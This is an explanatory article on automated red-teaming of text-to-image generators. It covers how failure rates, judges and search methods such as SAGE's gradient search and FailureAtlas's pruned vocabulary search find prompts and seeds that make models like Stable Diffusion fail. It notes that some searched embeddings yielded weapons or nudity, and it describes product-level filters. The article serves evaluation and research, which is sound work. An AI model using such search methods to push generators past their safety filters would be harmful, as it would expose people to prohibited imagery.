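# Automated red-teaming of text-to-image models: how searches for failures are scored

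## What does automated red-teaming of an image generator measure?

A text-to-image model, or generator, produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Red-teaming means testing a generator by trying to make it fail. People can do this by hand, writing prompts and looking at the pictures. In automated red-teaming, a program searches for the prompts, and a second program, the judge, usually checks the pictures. The result is a number, usually some kind of success rate. It depends on the generator, but also on how hard the first program searched, what the judge can detect, and how many bad pictures a prompt must produce before it counts as a failure.

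### Prompt, seed and failure rate

Much of the research on these searches concerns diffusion models. Developers train one by adding random noise to pictures until nothing recognisable remains and teaching a neural network to remove it a little at a time. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each of many steps. A text encoder, which is a language model such as CLIP or T5, turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and the network uses these at every step to steer the image towards the prompt. Stable Diffusion versions 1.1 to 2.1, open models that many of the early searches tested, work on a compressed form of the image, in what is called the latent space, and a decoder then turns the result into pixels.

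A random number generator, initialized with a number called the seed, produces the starting noise. The same prompt, seed and settings give the same picture, but changing the seed changes the picture, sometimes greatly. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), a large study of seeds, found that some consistently tend to produce greyscale pictures or large areas of sky. A classifier could identify which seed had produced a picture with over 99.9% accuracy.

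The random seed also affects whether an image matches its prompt. In *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for pairs of objects against various backgrounds. One seed produced 14 correct images out of 16, and another produced 3. In a larger test, they asked for four objects and generated 480 images per seed. The share of images with the correct count ranged from 28.3% to 41.0% across the five seeds they compared. Layout seems to be the cause, because a given seed tends to place objects in the same parts of the image, and four objects are easier to get right when the layout has four roomy places for them than when it crowds them into a small region.

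So a prompt does not simply work or fail. It has a failure rate. Write G(p, z) for the image that the generator makes from prompt p and starting noise z. The failure rate is then

F(p) = Pr[ G(p, z) is a failure ], with z random.

Nobody can compute F(p) exactly, so testers generate n images, each from a different seed, and estimate it as k/n, where k is the number of images that fail. The rate varies a good deal with what the prompt asks for. Across Li and colleagues' test prompts, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew the right number of objects in 75.0% of images when the number was two and in 16.7% when it was six.

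Besides diffusion models, there are autoregressive image generators, which build an image token by token, much as a chatbot builds a sentence. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026) traces them back to early systems such as DALL·E. OpenAI says GPT-4o's image generator works this way, according to heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) places the generator inside the language model itself, unlike the separate DALL·E 3 models. Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes a hybrid, a network of over 80 billion parameters that predicts text one token after another and produces images by diffusion. Autoregressive models sample their tokens at random, so the idea of a failure rate still applies to them even where there is no single field of starting noise.

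Outside testers often have limited access to image generators. Tencent released its model's weights, but noted that the leading systems are mostly closed. OpenAI offers its image models through ChatGPT, its coding product Codex and a programming interface. Users make about 4 billion images a week with them, according to the company figure reported in CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026). An outside tester sends in a prompt and gets back an image or a refusal. The tester cannot compute gradients, the derivatives a search uses to find small changes to the input that would make the output worse, and cannot cleanly separate the generator from the product around it.

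That product can include filters as well as the generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes checks on the prompt before generation and on the finished image before the user sees it. On a set of prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke violations, the GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst model and its filters together gave a safe image in 77.0% of cases, blocked the request or the image in 21.9%, and let an unsafe image through in 1.09%. The generator's own failure rate can't be inferred from the combined 1.09%, because the filters can stop a prompt before any image exists.

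### The loop

An automated search repeats the same few steps. It proposes a prompt, the generator makes one or more images from it, and the judge scores them. A rule then determines whether the attempt succeeded, meaning that the generator failed. The scores guide the next proposal, and this feedback distinguishes a search from a long list of prompts.

In each turn of the loop, *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes an object and perhaps an attribute or two from a fixed vocabulary, fits them into a template sentence, and has the generator make 25 images. A multimodal language model (one that reads pictures as well as text) then picks the closest description of each image from a multiple-choice list. If fewer than 80% of its answers match the prompt, the system records the combination as an error slice, meaning one on which the generator fails too often.

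Searches differ most in how they use the scores. FailureAtlas uses them to decide which branches of its vocabulary to skip. SAGE, the system introduced in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023), follows gradients back through the generator. *APT* (2026) gives an agent the tested prompts along with their scores. The agent is told to work out what the low-scoring prompts have in common and to write new prompts, most aimed at those weaknesses and a few at things the model already does well. APT is meant to produce training material, but it uses the same feedback as a red team.

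### One prompt, three kinds of result

Liu and colleagues report "a photo of a cat chasing dogs" as one of their prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model released in late 2022. The scene is easy to picture, but the model often failed to generate it. The prompt shows how the same experiment can produce three quite different results.

The first result is a pass or fail for one image. SAGE's judge adds up the scores that a group of image classifiers and an object detector give for the object the prompt names first, here the cat. A common failure with this prompt was an unidentifiable creature chasing a dog, which the judge should fail. But the judge doesn't check for the chasing, so a cat asleep next to a dog would pass. Liu and colleagues therefore also had three people score each image from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the whole prompt, and counted an average of 3 or more as correct.

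Judging whether a prompt fails takes many images. For each prompt that a search found, Liu and colleagues generated 100 images and measured the share that failed. The share was 66% for the cat chasing dogs. Replacing "chasing" with "playing with" lowered it to 29%, so the verb accounts for much of the failure rate. Whether a prompt counts as a failure also depends on the chosen threshold. Liu and colleagues set it at 10% for prompts in ordinary language, so both versions count. For searches over token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, they required 80%. Under that threshold, the same images would not make the "chasing" prompt a failure.

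The search success rate is the share of runs that find a prompt whose failure rate is above the threshold. A run starts from "a photo of a cat" and adds up to ten words, one at a time. A run that reaches the prompt with the cat chasing dogs counts as one success, whether that prompt fails 11% of the time or 97%. Over 512 repetitions with 20 common objects, 59.8% of runs on Stable Diffusion 2.1 succeeded, with people checking the images.

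Liu and colleagues report that 59.8% of search runs succeeded and that the prompts the search found had an average failure rate of 67.5%. Neither figure is the share of pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1 gets wrong, because the first counts runs and the second leaves out every run that found no such prompt. The search success rate depends on the search as well as the generator. When Liu and colleagues kept the same generator and threshold but used a simpler search, which always took the word that most lowered a classifier's score for the object, 6.4% of runs succeeded.

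Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make the general version of this point about attacks on language models in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the attacks allowed, what counts as success and how individual verdicts are combined. If a study does not specify which probability it is estimating, more data will not help. They also distinguish the judge from the criterion it stands in for. Testers want to know whether an output is bad by the definition that matters, and the judge is often a poor instrument for finding out.

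### False alarms and misses

A judge can raise a false alarm, reporting a failure when the image is correct, or miss a failure by passing the image. Detecting either error requires a reference label, which is the verdict of people who looked at the image.

Terms such as "false negative" can be confusing here because most judges were first built as object detectors, for which "positive" means that the object is present. If a detector misses a cat that is in the picture, it has made a false negative. In a search for failures, the same mistake is a false alarm, because a correct image is counted as a failure of the generator. Liu and colleagues use the detector's terms, so in their work a "true negative" is a real failure of the generator and a "false negative" is an error by the judge.

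| In the image | Judge finds | As a test for failures | As a test for cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | A cat | Correct pass | True positive |
| A cat | No cat | False alarm | False negative |
| No cat | No cat | Real failure found | True negative |
| No cat | A cat | Miss | False positive |

False alarms make the search look more successful than it is, while misses hide real failures and so make the generator look better. False alarms also misdirect the search, because the judge's score decides where to look next. A search that is rewarded whenever the judge overlooks a cat will move toward images in which cats are easy to overlook. Liu and colleagues found early on that most of the images with the highest failure scores clearly showed the object, but the classifiers had failed to detect it.

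Missed failures can distort the measured rate just as much. Stable Diffusion 2.1 tended to read "a photo of a cat drawing a flower" as a request for a drawing of a cat and a flower. SAGE's judge accepted such pictures because they contained a cat, and it put the failure rate at 6%, while human annotators put it at 95%. Adjusting the detector would not fix this, because it checked only for a cat and not for the rest of what the prompt described.

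Reference labels are not perfectly reliable either. For about three quarters of the images, Liu and colleagues' three annotators gave identical scores or differed by one point in one score. They differed more on the rest, though seldom by much.

### What counts as a failure

A missing object is the simplest kind of failure and the one an object detector is best suited to detect. It can be very common for some prompts. For "a photo of a cat fighting fish", 97% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's images had no cat, apparently because the model interpreted "fighting fish" as the name of a species.

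Often the image contains the requested object, but with the wrong attribute or in the wrong number. In examples Chen and colleagues give from somewhat later models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo often drew a red tomato when asked for a pink one, though it could draw a purple one, and had trouble drawing a specified number of scissors. FLUX.1-dev often failed to draw a grey camera. The image models of 2026 handle most simple requests like these, and testers have moved on to harder ones. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, ask for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131, and for a compass whose needle points towards the setting sun. The models draw the compass well but usually get the needle's direction wrong.

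Another kind of failure is a distorted image. The grading checklist in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) includes faulty anatomy or geometry, duplicated subjects, illegible lettering and colours that bleed from one object into the next. Classifiers do not reliably detect distorted images. Liu and colleagues produced some that meant nothing to a human viewer, yet two classifiers, one of them built for robustness, assigned them to the intended category with high confidence.

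In tests for unsafe content, an image generator fails when it produces something the developer's policy prohibits, such as nudity, gore or weapons. A detector that overlooks a weapon therefore misses a real failure and makes the generator look safer than it is. The same kind of error has the opposite effect in tests of whether the generator draws what the prompt requests, because a detector that overlooks a requested cat reports a failure that did not occur.

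Demographic skew is a different kind of failure because no single image can show it. If a prompt for a photo of a doctor gives a man for 95 of 100 seeds, something may well be wrong with the generator, even though nothing is wrong with any one picture. The judge can only record an attribute for each image, so someone has to choose a standard and compare the tally with it to find the failure. The search in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) looks for prompts that mention no gender, race or age but still produce lopsided sets of pictures.

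### A search is not a benchmark

The usual way to test a generator is a benchmark, a list of prompts fixed in advance. Running the generator on prompts p₁ to pₘ and averaging the verdicts estimates the mean of F(p₁) to F(pₘ), which is how often the generator fails on those prompts. One image per prompt is enough for this estimate, and *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* uses one image per prompt, with 48 prompts and four generators. But one image is weak evidence about any particular prompt, because a prompt that fails three times in ten passes a single trial 70% of the time.

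An average score applies only to the list of prompts used in the test. Hu and colleagues note that scores on GenEval, a 2023 benchmark that tests for objects, colours, positions and small counts, have risen from 0.61 to about 0.90. They wrote 801 prompts to be as hard as possible, and the best image model they tested, Google's Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement on 23.9% of the tasks they could score. Both benchmarks describe current generators accurately, but on different prompts. OpenAI warns in its system card that the rates it reports come from a fixed adversarial set and do not represent how often such prompts arise in real use.

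A search looks for a prompt p where F(p) is high, rather than averaging over a fixed list. When people confirm what it found, the result shows that this generator fails on this prompt. Varying the prompt can then locate the failure more precisely, as changing "chasing" to "playing with" did. Chen and colleagues argue that fixed lists are poor at this because their prompts often combine several demands, so it is unclear which one caused a failure. Fixed lists also contain only what their makers thought of. A generator whose developers have worked to remove bias can look balanced on the usual curated prompts but not when the context changes. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* reports prompts that expose such bias in one of these models.

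An automated search cannot measure how often users get a bad picture. It keeps prompts because they fail, so their average failure rate is high by construction. Liu and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for five objects that their search had identified as fragile, using the plainest words and random seeds, and 2.7% of the pictures were unrelated to the request. The prompts composed by the search failed 67.5% of the time. A search that finds no failures also proves little, since the simpler method found none in more than nine runs out of ten on a generator where SAGE succeeded in most. Estimating how often users get a bad picture would require knowing how often they type such prompts, and that information is in the logs of the company that runs the generator.

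## How does a gradient-guided search find failing prompts?

SAGE, the search that found the cat chasing dogs, needs access to the generator's weights to compute the gradient of the judge's score. Following that gradient should lead to a prompt for which the generator leaves out the requested object. But a word like "chasing" can't be changed slightly, the way 0.50 can be changed to 0.51. SAGE therefore searches among token embeddings, whose numbers can change gradually, and then looks for a real word close to what it found.

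### From the image back to the prompt

Each run starts from the template "A photo of a [class]", where [class] is the key object, such as a cat. Liu and colleagues chose this template because many generators learn from captions of this form and it often gives the best images. It also means the judge only has to detect one object. When they removed the template and allowed more general prompts, the search success rate on Stable Diffusion 2.1 rose from 59.8% to 75.2%.

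The judge's score is the sum of the probabilities that its classifiers and object detector give for the key object:

D(I) = P₁(I) + P₂(I) + … + P_q(I)

Here I is the image, q is the number of models in the judge, and Pᵢ(I) is the probability from model i. A high D means the judge detects the object, so the search tries to lower D. Liu and colleagues use this convention in their main text, but their appendix defines the score so that a high value means the object is absent. With their update rule, a search using the appendix definition would make the cat easier to see.

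SAGE adds an extra embedding after the template and adjusts it to lower the score. At first this embedding corresponds to no word. The generator makes an image, the judge scores it, and SAGE backpropagates from the score through the judge and the generator to the extra embedding. It then shifts the embedding slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats.

Without constraints, this process ends at embeddings far from any word. Appending one of them to "A photo of a cat" made the generator always draw a car. Others made the same target object appear across prompts with different subjects and wording, and some produced weapons or nudity. These results show that a generator can be very sensitive to its text input, but no user can type such an embedding.

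### Getting back to real words

SAGE keeps the search near real words with the help of a language model, LLaMA 7B, which Meta released in early 2023. Given the prompt so far, LLaMA proposes at least 100 words that could come next. SAGE looks up their embeddings, picks a random starting point within the range of their values, and then tries to increase this quantity:

L(z, τ) = −D(G(z, τ)) + λ · S(τₓ, τ_c)

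The symbols mean the following:

- z is the starting noise, which stays fixed while the search looks for one word.
- τ is the embedding of the whole prompt, including the part under search.
- G(z, τ) is the image that the generator makes from them, and D is the judge's score for it.
- τₓ is the embedding of the next word, and τ_c is the embedding of the candidate word nearest to it.
- S is cosine similarity, which is highest when two embeddings point in the same direction.
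- λ is a weight, set to 0.1.

L rises when the object fades from the image, and also when the embedding moves closer to a real word. Machine-learning papers usually minimise a loss, but SAGE climbs this one. At each step it changes the part of τ under search by this rule:

τ ← τ + r · α · sgn(∇L)

∇L is the gradient of L, and sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every number in the embedding moves up or down by the same amount. The step size α is 0.05, and r is a random factor between 0 and 1 that helps the search escape places where every small change makes L worse but a larger change could improve it. SAGE takes up to 100 of these steps for each word and keeps every number between −2.5 and 2.5, a range that 100 steps of the maximum size, 0.05, would just cross.

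After the last step, SAGE adds the candidate with the highest cosine similarity to τₓ to the prompt. Suppose LLaMA's list for "A photo of a cat" includes "sitting", "chasing" and "with", and the embedding is closest to "chasing". The prompt becomes "A photo of a cat chasing", LLaMA lists words that could follow it, and SAGE repeats the search with new starting noise. The run ends when the sentence is complete or SAGE has added ten words.

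In each round, SAGE optimises two embeddings, one for the next word and one for the word after it. It looks ahead because a word may leave the cat intact but allow the following word to remove it. "Fighting", for example, can become part of a species name only once "fish" follows. The similarity term applies to the first embedding, and SAGE keeps only the word it finds for that one. The next round replaces the second embedding with a search among new candidates.

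Because z stays fixed within a round, the search chooses each word based on a single image. The word might remove the cat from that image but have no effect with another seed. Using new noise for each word makes this less likely, and the 100 images that Liu and colleagues generated from each finished prompt show how often the failure recurs with other seeds.

SAGE builds a sentence up from a plain opening. *Stable Diffusion is Unstable*, from the same period, starts with a complete prompt that works and searches for a very similar one that fails. Both methods use Stable Diffusion's public code and weights.

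### What the gradient adds

The simpler search that succeeded in only 6.4% of runs on Stable Diffusion 2.1 was a greedy search without the gradient. Liu and colleagues again had LLaMA propose 100 words at each position, but the greedy search tried them all and kept the one whose image scored lowest. The prompts it found also caused failures less often than SAGE's, at an average rate of 29.5% compared with 67.5%.

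SAGE's advantage probably does not come from generating more images. If the greedy search made one image per candidate, it made up to 1,000 in a run of ten words, and SAGE's 100 steps per word come to the same number. But some of the advantage may come from differences other than the gradient. Unlike SAGE, the greedy search did not look a word ahead, and it used the score of a single classifier rather than the whole judge.

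The comparison is cleaner for embeddings that need not match any word, where the baseline drew embeddings at random. The baseline never succeeded, while SAGE succeeded in 87.5% of runs, even though Liu and colleagues set a much stricter failure-rate threshold for embeddings than for prompts. Random draws are very unlikely to find an embedding that causes failures in a space with so many dimensions, and the gradient makes the search practical.

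The choice of language model seems to matter less. Liu and colleagues ran the prompt search 256 times each with LLaMA, the older GPT-2 and T5. All three led to failing prompts in 57% to 61% of runs. When the human annotators also required the prompt to make sense, the rate fell to 56.3% with LLaMA, 48.0% with GPT-2 and 49.2% with T5. A longer list of candidates also led to more nonsensical prompts.

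### Searching over seeds

The same idea can be applied to the starting noise. The prompt stays at "A photo of a cat", and the search looks for a small change d to the noise z, with no entry larger than 1 in either direction, that makes the cat disappear. This is harder than searching over prompts. The text embedding enters the generator at every denoising step, so the derivatives only have to be carried back a short way to reach it. For the prompt search, SAGE takes the gradient from five steps before the end. The starting noise enters only once, at the beginning, so the derivatives have to be carried back through all the steps.

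The derivatives must pass back through every denoising step, and each step multiplies them by another factor, so they can shrink towards zero (the vanishing-gradient problem). If each step shrank them to 0.9 of their size, about 12% would remain after 20 steps and less than a billionth after 200. The update uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient would be enough in exact arithmetic, but on a computer, rounding errors swamp numbers that small, or the computer stores them as zero.

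SAGE gets round it with a residual connection, a shortcut that feeds the change d in a second time near the end of the process. Twenty steps before the image is finished, it replaces the half-denoised image zₜ with

zₜ* = 0.9 · zₜ + 0.1 · d

The derivatives can now reach d through 20 steps instead of all of them. SAGE updates d by the same sign rule as before and adds d to the starting noise. After the search, it generates the final image without the shortcut.

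The resulting gradient is an approximation because it gives the change that would hide the cat if made 20 steps before the end, while SAGE applies that change at the beginning. Liu and colleagues checked that the shortcut did not itself spoil the images. The classifier's top prediction differed in 0.02% of 256,000 image pairs generated with and without the shortcut.

They also tried other positions for the shortcut. When the gradient came from only one or five steps before the end, the search tended to change the picture's style but not the cat's outline, so people confirmed somewhat fewer of the failures. At 40 steps, the gradient began to vanish again, and the search failed to meet its own automatic criterion in 14% of runs.

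With the shortcut at 20 steps, people confirmed a failure in 80.7% of runs on Stable Diffusion 2.1, compared with 12.5% for a standard gradient attack without it. Three quarters of what the standard attack found was noise that the generator would be unlikely to draw, compared with 12.7% for SAGE. The test for unlikely noise would reject about 5% of ordinary samples.

Some of the failed images were distorted beyond recognition, and the others looked natural but showed only a background that usually goes with the object. The distorted images came from connected regions of noise, where neighbouring values gave similar images even with a different prompt. Liu and colleagues infer that ordinary sampling can produce these images with non-zero probability. This is a weak claim, because the noise has thousands of dimensions, and a region of such a space can have non-zero probability but never be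 sampled in practice.

The evidence on missing objects is better, because the SAGE study also measured how often random noise has the same effect. The study ran SAGE on all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and ranked them by how quickly the search succeeded. It then tested five common objects from the top of that list (umbrella, basketball, car, unicycle and alp) with random noise. Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave unrelated images 2.7% of the time, compared with 9.2% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, also from 2022, and 50.5% for GLIDE, an OpenAI model from 2021. The regions of bad noise were also largest in GLIDE and smallest in Stable Diffusion 2.1. The size of these regions may be a useful sign of how fragile a generator is, though three models are too few to establish a rule.

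Vanishing gradients are less of a problem in some newer generators because they need fewer denoising steps. Chen and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev with 50 steps, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo needs only four and SDXL Turbo one.

### What went wrong on Stable Diffusion 2.1

The prompts that the search found are easy for a person to understand and, by Liu and colleagues' count, at most 15 words long. The most surprising ones fail because of a single verb, as the prompt with the cat chasing dogs does. "A photo of a cat and fish" usually came out well, but replacing "and" with "fighting" removed the cat from 97% of the images. "Tracking" had nearly the same effect in a prompt with a cat and bears, at 96%.

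Liu and colleagues suggest three causes. A verb can attach to the wrong noun, as in "fighting fish". The scene may be rare in photographs, such as a cat teaching a horse to walk. Or the action may require the animal to take a shape the generator draws badly, which is how they explain the unidentifiable creatures that chase the dogs.

They sorted the prompts by hand into ten types and compared Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DeepFloyd, a generator released in 2023. Stable Diffusion 2.1 encodes prompts with CLIP, which was trained to match whole captions to pictures. DeepFloyd uses T5-XXL, a large language model trained on text. The table gives the average share of images that people judged to be failures, for five of the types.

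| Type of failure | Example | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular actions | "Chasing" removes the cat | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| Noun and verb | A cat drawing a flower becomes a drawing of a cat and a flower | 90.4% | 26.5% |
| Noun and adjective | The adjective attaches to the wrong object | 91.5% | 31.4% |
| Subject and object | A wine bottle grows a cat's head | 78.9% | 42.6% |
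| Words with strong visual associations | "Khasi people" dominates a prompt about a cat | 73.3% | 38.6% |

The other five types were also common on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The failure rate was 80.7% for prompts with several objects, 95.5% for numbers, 87.3% for parts of objects, 89.5% for viewpoints and 71.8% for fractions. A request for cat feet produced fluffy human feet. Adding "looking from below" sometimes increased the number of cats facing straight ahead.

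DeepFloyd's largest gains are in prompts that depend on grammar, which fits Liu and colleagues' view that the text encoder causes many of these failures. DeepFloyd also did better on prompts with several objects, numbers or fractions, though it was far from reliable. But a better encoder does not help if the generator cannot draw what has been encoded. When prompted for half a cat, DeepFloyd might produce a cat's face floating on its own. In a third of its images for the difficult actions, every object was present but looked strange or distorted. The two generators also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the encoder's effect. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also uses a CLIP encoder but does not make the "fighting fish" mistake, so that mistake is not a problem with CLIP encoders in general.

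The table probably overstates DeepFloyd's reliability if the prompts came from searches on Stable Diffusion 2.1, since those searches would have selected prompts that made that model fail. When Liu and colleagues ran SAGE on DeepFloyd itself, 52.1% of runs succeeded, and the prompts it found produced failures 60.4% of the time. Both figures are only about seven points below those for Stable Diffusion 2.1. DeepFloyd avoided many of the older model's failures, but the new search found many others.

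### Which of these failures remain

All of these generators date from 2021 to 2023, so their failure rates are out of date. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) tested later open models on 27 types of failure, using 25 to 30 handwritten prompts for each type and human judges for the images. Its percentages are not directly comparable with SAGE's because the prompts differ, but they do show which problems have eased.

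Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 2024, attached colours to the right objects in 96.7% of images, compared with 40% for SDXL, from 2023. Actions remained difficult, with 52% correct for FLUX.1-dev, 20% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 12% for SDXL. The best score for perspective was 33.3%. None of the five models got any images right in the main counting test, which asked for things like exactly two red apples and three yellow bananas on a plate.

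Closed models had improved more by 2025. In *AMVICC* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image fell below the pass mark only in counting and written text, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large fell below it in every category.

*Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey by Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, covers negation, counting and spatial relations, and finds that models that handle each one accurately alone do much worse when a prompt combines them. Liu and colleagues had noticed something similar in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the prompt "several people and a panda" could yield an image of only pandas. Unusual scenes also still cause errors. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a butterfly in a beehive, where diffusion models may ignore or distort the hive because they associate butterflies so strongly with flowers.

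Comparing old and new generators on the same prompts would give a fairer history of these failures. Stanford AIMS Lab's *FineGRAIN (T2I)* now makes that possible, with human verdicts on 760 prompts for 17 generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 to GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana 2.

### Where the method stops working

SAGE's score measures only whether one object is present, yet several of the ten types involve other properties, such as number and viewpoint. The search found these indirectly. Liu and colleagues noticed that when a prompt for a cat produced some images without one, many of the other images were wrong in another way. The score can't guide the search toward a prompt that always produces a clear cat but shows the wrong number of cats or shows the cat from the wrong side. The key object must also be one that the judge's classifiers can recognize. The main experiments used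 20 common objects, such as cats, trains and chairs, each matched to the relevant ImageNet categories.

The judge has to be differentiable too, meaning that a small change in the image must produce a small change in the score. Many current judges are multimodal language models that output words or a single digit. In *APT*, the judge used for the training reward outputs 1 if the image meets a criterion and 0 if it does not. Almost any small change to an image does not change that digit, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

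The most serious restriction is that the method needs access to the generator. Some recent open models are so large that computing gradients requires a lot of hardware. At two bytes each, the parameters of Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 fill over 160 gigabytes, twice the memory of the largest graphics card that Liu and colleagues used. Autoregressive generators are difficult because they choose between separate tokens, and that choice has no gradient. The method cannot be used at all on closed models such as OpenAI's. Even if someone finds a failing prompt for a closed model by other means, it may soon be impossible to check, because the company can withdraw the model. OpenAI set December 1, 2026 as the retirement date for GPT Image 1.5, according to IMG.LY, a software company that benchmarks image generators.

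A tester could run SAGE on an open generator and try the resulting prompts on a closed one. Some would also cause failures there, especially those that describe unusual scenes. Others, like the one with the cat fighting fish, depend on a quirk of one model.

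## How do searches work without gradients?

Someone who can only send prompts to a generator and look at the images can still search for failures. Images take time and money to make, so a good method makes only a small share of the possible ones. FailureAtlas skips large parts of its vocabulary, and reinforcement learning concentrates on the kinds of prompt that have already given bad results. MultiMon makes no images during its search, because it looks for sentences that a text encoder confuses with each other. Bias-Guided Prompt Search reads the generator's internal state while an image is being made, which requires more access than an ordinary user has.

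### A vocabulary arranged in trees

FailureAtlas uses a vocabulary of 758 entities, such as a dog or a tower, and 437 attributes, including colours, numbers, materials, actions and lighting. Chen and colleagues had a language model propose the words, then added common ones from COCO Captions, a collection of picture captions, and from the T2I-CompBench benchmark. They left out proper nouns, so the vocabulary has "tower" but not "Eiffel Tower". To check its coverage, they compared it with two other benchmarks and matched about 90% of the entities and attributes in them.

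Each entity is the root of a tree. The second layer adds one attribute to it and the third adds two. Chen and colleagues stopped at the third layer. A path can use only one attribute from each category, so a dog can't be both big and small. A language model also marks which entity-attribute pairs make sense. Without these restrictions, the vocabulary would give about 72.5 million combinations. Chen and colleagues put the search space at about 7.36 million.

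The search is breadth-first, so it tests every entity alone before adding any attributes, and finishes each layer before starting the next. For each combination, it fills in a template with slots for the object, action and background, and a language model corrects the grammar. The plain wording makes it easier to attribute a failure to the combination rather than to an odd phrase.

The generator then makes 25 images, and the judge, an open multimodal model called Qwen2-VL-72B, answers multiple-choice questions about each one. The first question asks what the object is, and each of the others asks about one attribute. The options are the right answer, up to five similar alternatives from the same subcategory, "Others" and "Can not answer". The judge is instructed to choose "Can not answer" when the object is distorted or ambiguous.

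A slice counts as an error slice when its success rate falls below 80%. The success rate is the share of the judge's answers that are favourable, not the share of images that match the prompt. If all 25 images for "a pink tomato" showed a red one, the judge would mark the object right and the colour wrong each time, so the success rate would be 50% even though every image had failed.

### Which branches to skip

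Testing all 7.36 million combinations would take 184 million images. FailureAtlas avoids most of them by pruning. When a combination fails, the search skips every longer combination that contains it, on the assumption that extra attributes only make a prompt harder. Part of the tree for "dog" might go like this:

1. "A dog" gives 25 answers, all of them correct. It passes, and the search goes on to add attributes.
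2. "A jumping dog" gives 50 answers, because there are now two questions about each image. If 36 are correct, the success rate is 72%, and the search records an error slice.
3. "A small jumping dog" contains a combination that has already failed. The search skips it and makes no images.

If "a jumping dog" had scored 84%, the search could have gone on to "a small jumping dog". If "a small dog" had also passed and the longer prompt had then failed, the tester would know that the generator could handle each attribute alone but not both together. Chen and colleagues call such failures minimal, because no shorter part of the prompt fails.

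The rule greatly reduces testing on a weak generator. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, the search had to test only 4.2% of the third layer. But it also left whole trees unexplored, because 162 of the 758 entities failed on their own. As generators improve, they fail less often, so the rule cuts fewer branches. SDXL Turbo, from 2023, required testing more than twice as many combinations as Stable Diffusion 1.5. On the best image models of 2026, which handle most simple requests, the search would probably have to test much more of the tree and go deeper to find many failures.

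Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption behind pruning is sometimes false. For example, "a strawberry" can be harder than "a red strawberry" because the colour makes the request less ambiguous. If the plain strawberry failed, the search would skip the red one even if it would have worked. They reply that the shorter prompt's failure is real and is what they are looking for. That is a good defence of a list of minimal failures, but the skipped combinations are untested, so the results do not show that red strawberries fail too.

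The scoring can also break the assumption. Suppose the generator always draws a dog but makes it jump only half the time. "A jumping dog" then scores 75% and fails. If the generator also always gets the size right, "a small jumping dog" scores 83% and passes, because the correct sizes raise the average even though the dog jumps no more often. Exceptions of either kind seem rare in practice, at least on SDXL Turbo. In a sample of 1,000 minimal failures from that generator, over 98% of the combinations one step further down also failed.

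### Guessing where the next failure is

Pruning determines which combinations the search can skip, but the order of the rest still matters when there are too many to test. Chen and colleagues noticed that failures cluster. If a generator fails to draw an animal making one large movement, it often fails on other large movements by the same animal.

Chen and colleagues used this pattern to train a small neural network that predicts a combination's success rate from T5 text encoder embeddings of the entity and its attributes. They retrained it after every 10,000 combinations, and the search tested the combinations with the lowest predicted success rates first. The network only sets the order of testing. The generator still makes 25 images for each combination, and the judge checks them.

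With the predictor, the search found failures about twice as fast. In the third layer for Stable Diffusion 1.5, it found its first 10,000 error slices in about 12,500 tests, a hit rate of 80%, compared with 44% across all the combinations tested in that layer. The advantage disappears if the search runs to the end, because it then tests the same combinations as it would without the predictor, in a different order. If the number of tests is limited, the search prioritises combinations that resemble earlier failures, so it could miss an isolated failure in an otherwise reliable part of the vocabulary.

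### Does scarce training data explain the failures?

Chen and colleagues also used their vocabulary to look for a cause of the failures. They sampled a million examples from LAION-2B-en, the public collection used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, and counted how often each entity and attribute appeared. On average, those the generator handled badly were less common.

They then attributed a failure to scarce data if the entity's frequency fell below a chosen multiple of the average for its layer. Many of the failing entities met this test, but it is weaker evidence than the first comparison. A few very common words can raise the average so far that most words fall below it, whether or not the generator can draw them.

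Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 also failed on fairly common entities such as "badminton" and "sensor". Rare objects may also be harder for the judge to recognise, so some of the correlation could come from false alarms. Chen and colleagues say that adding data would not necessarily fix a failure.

For two generators from 2024, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and FLUX.1-dev, there are only examples and not a full map, so the evidence for the link to training data comes from one old generator. FLUX.1-dev had trouble with bent keys and rarely made a camera square when asked. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo could fail on something as simple as a rubber band.

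### Rewarding a program for bad images

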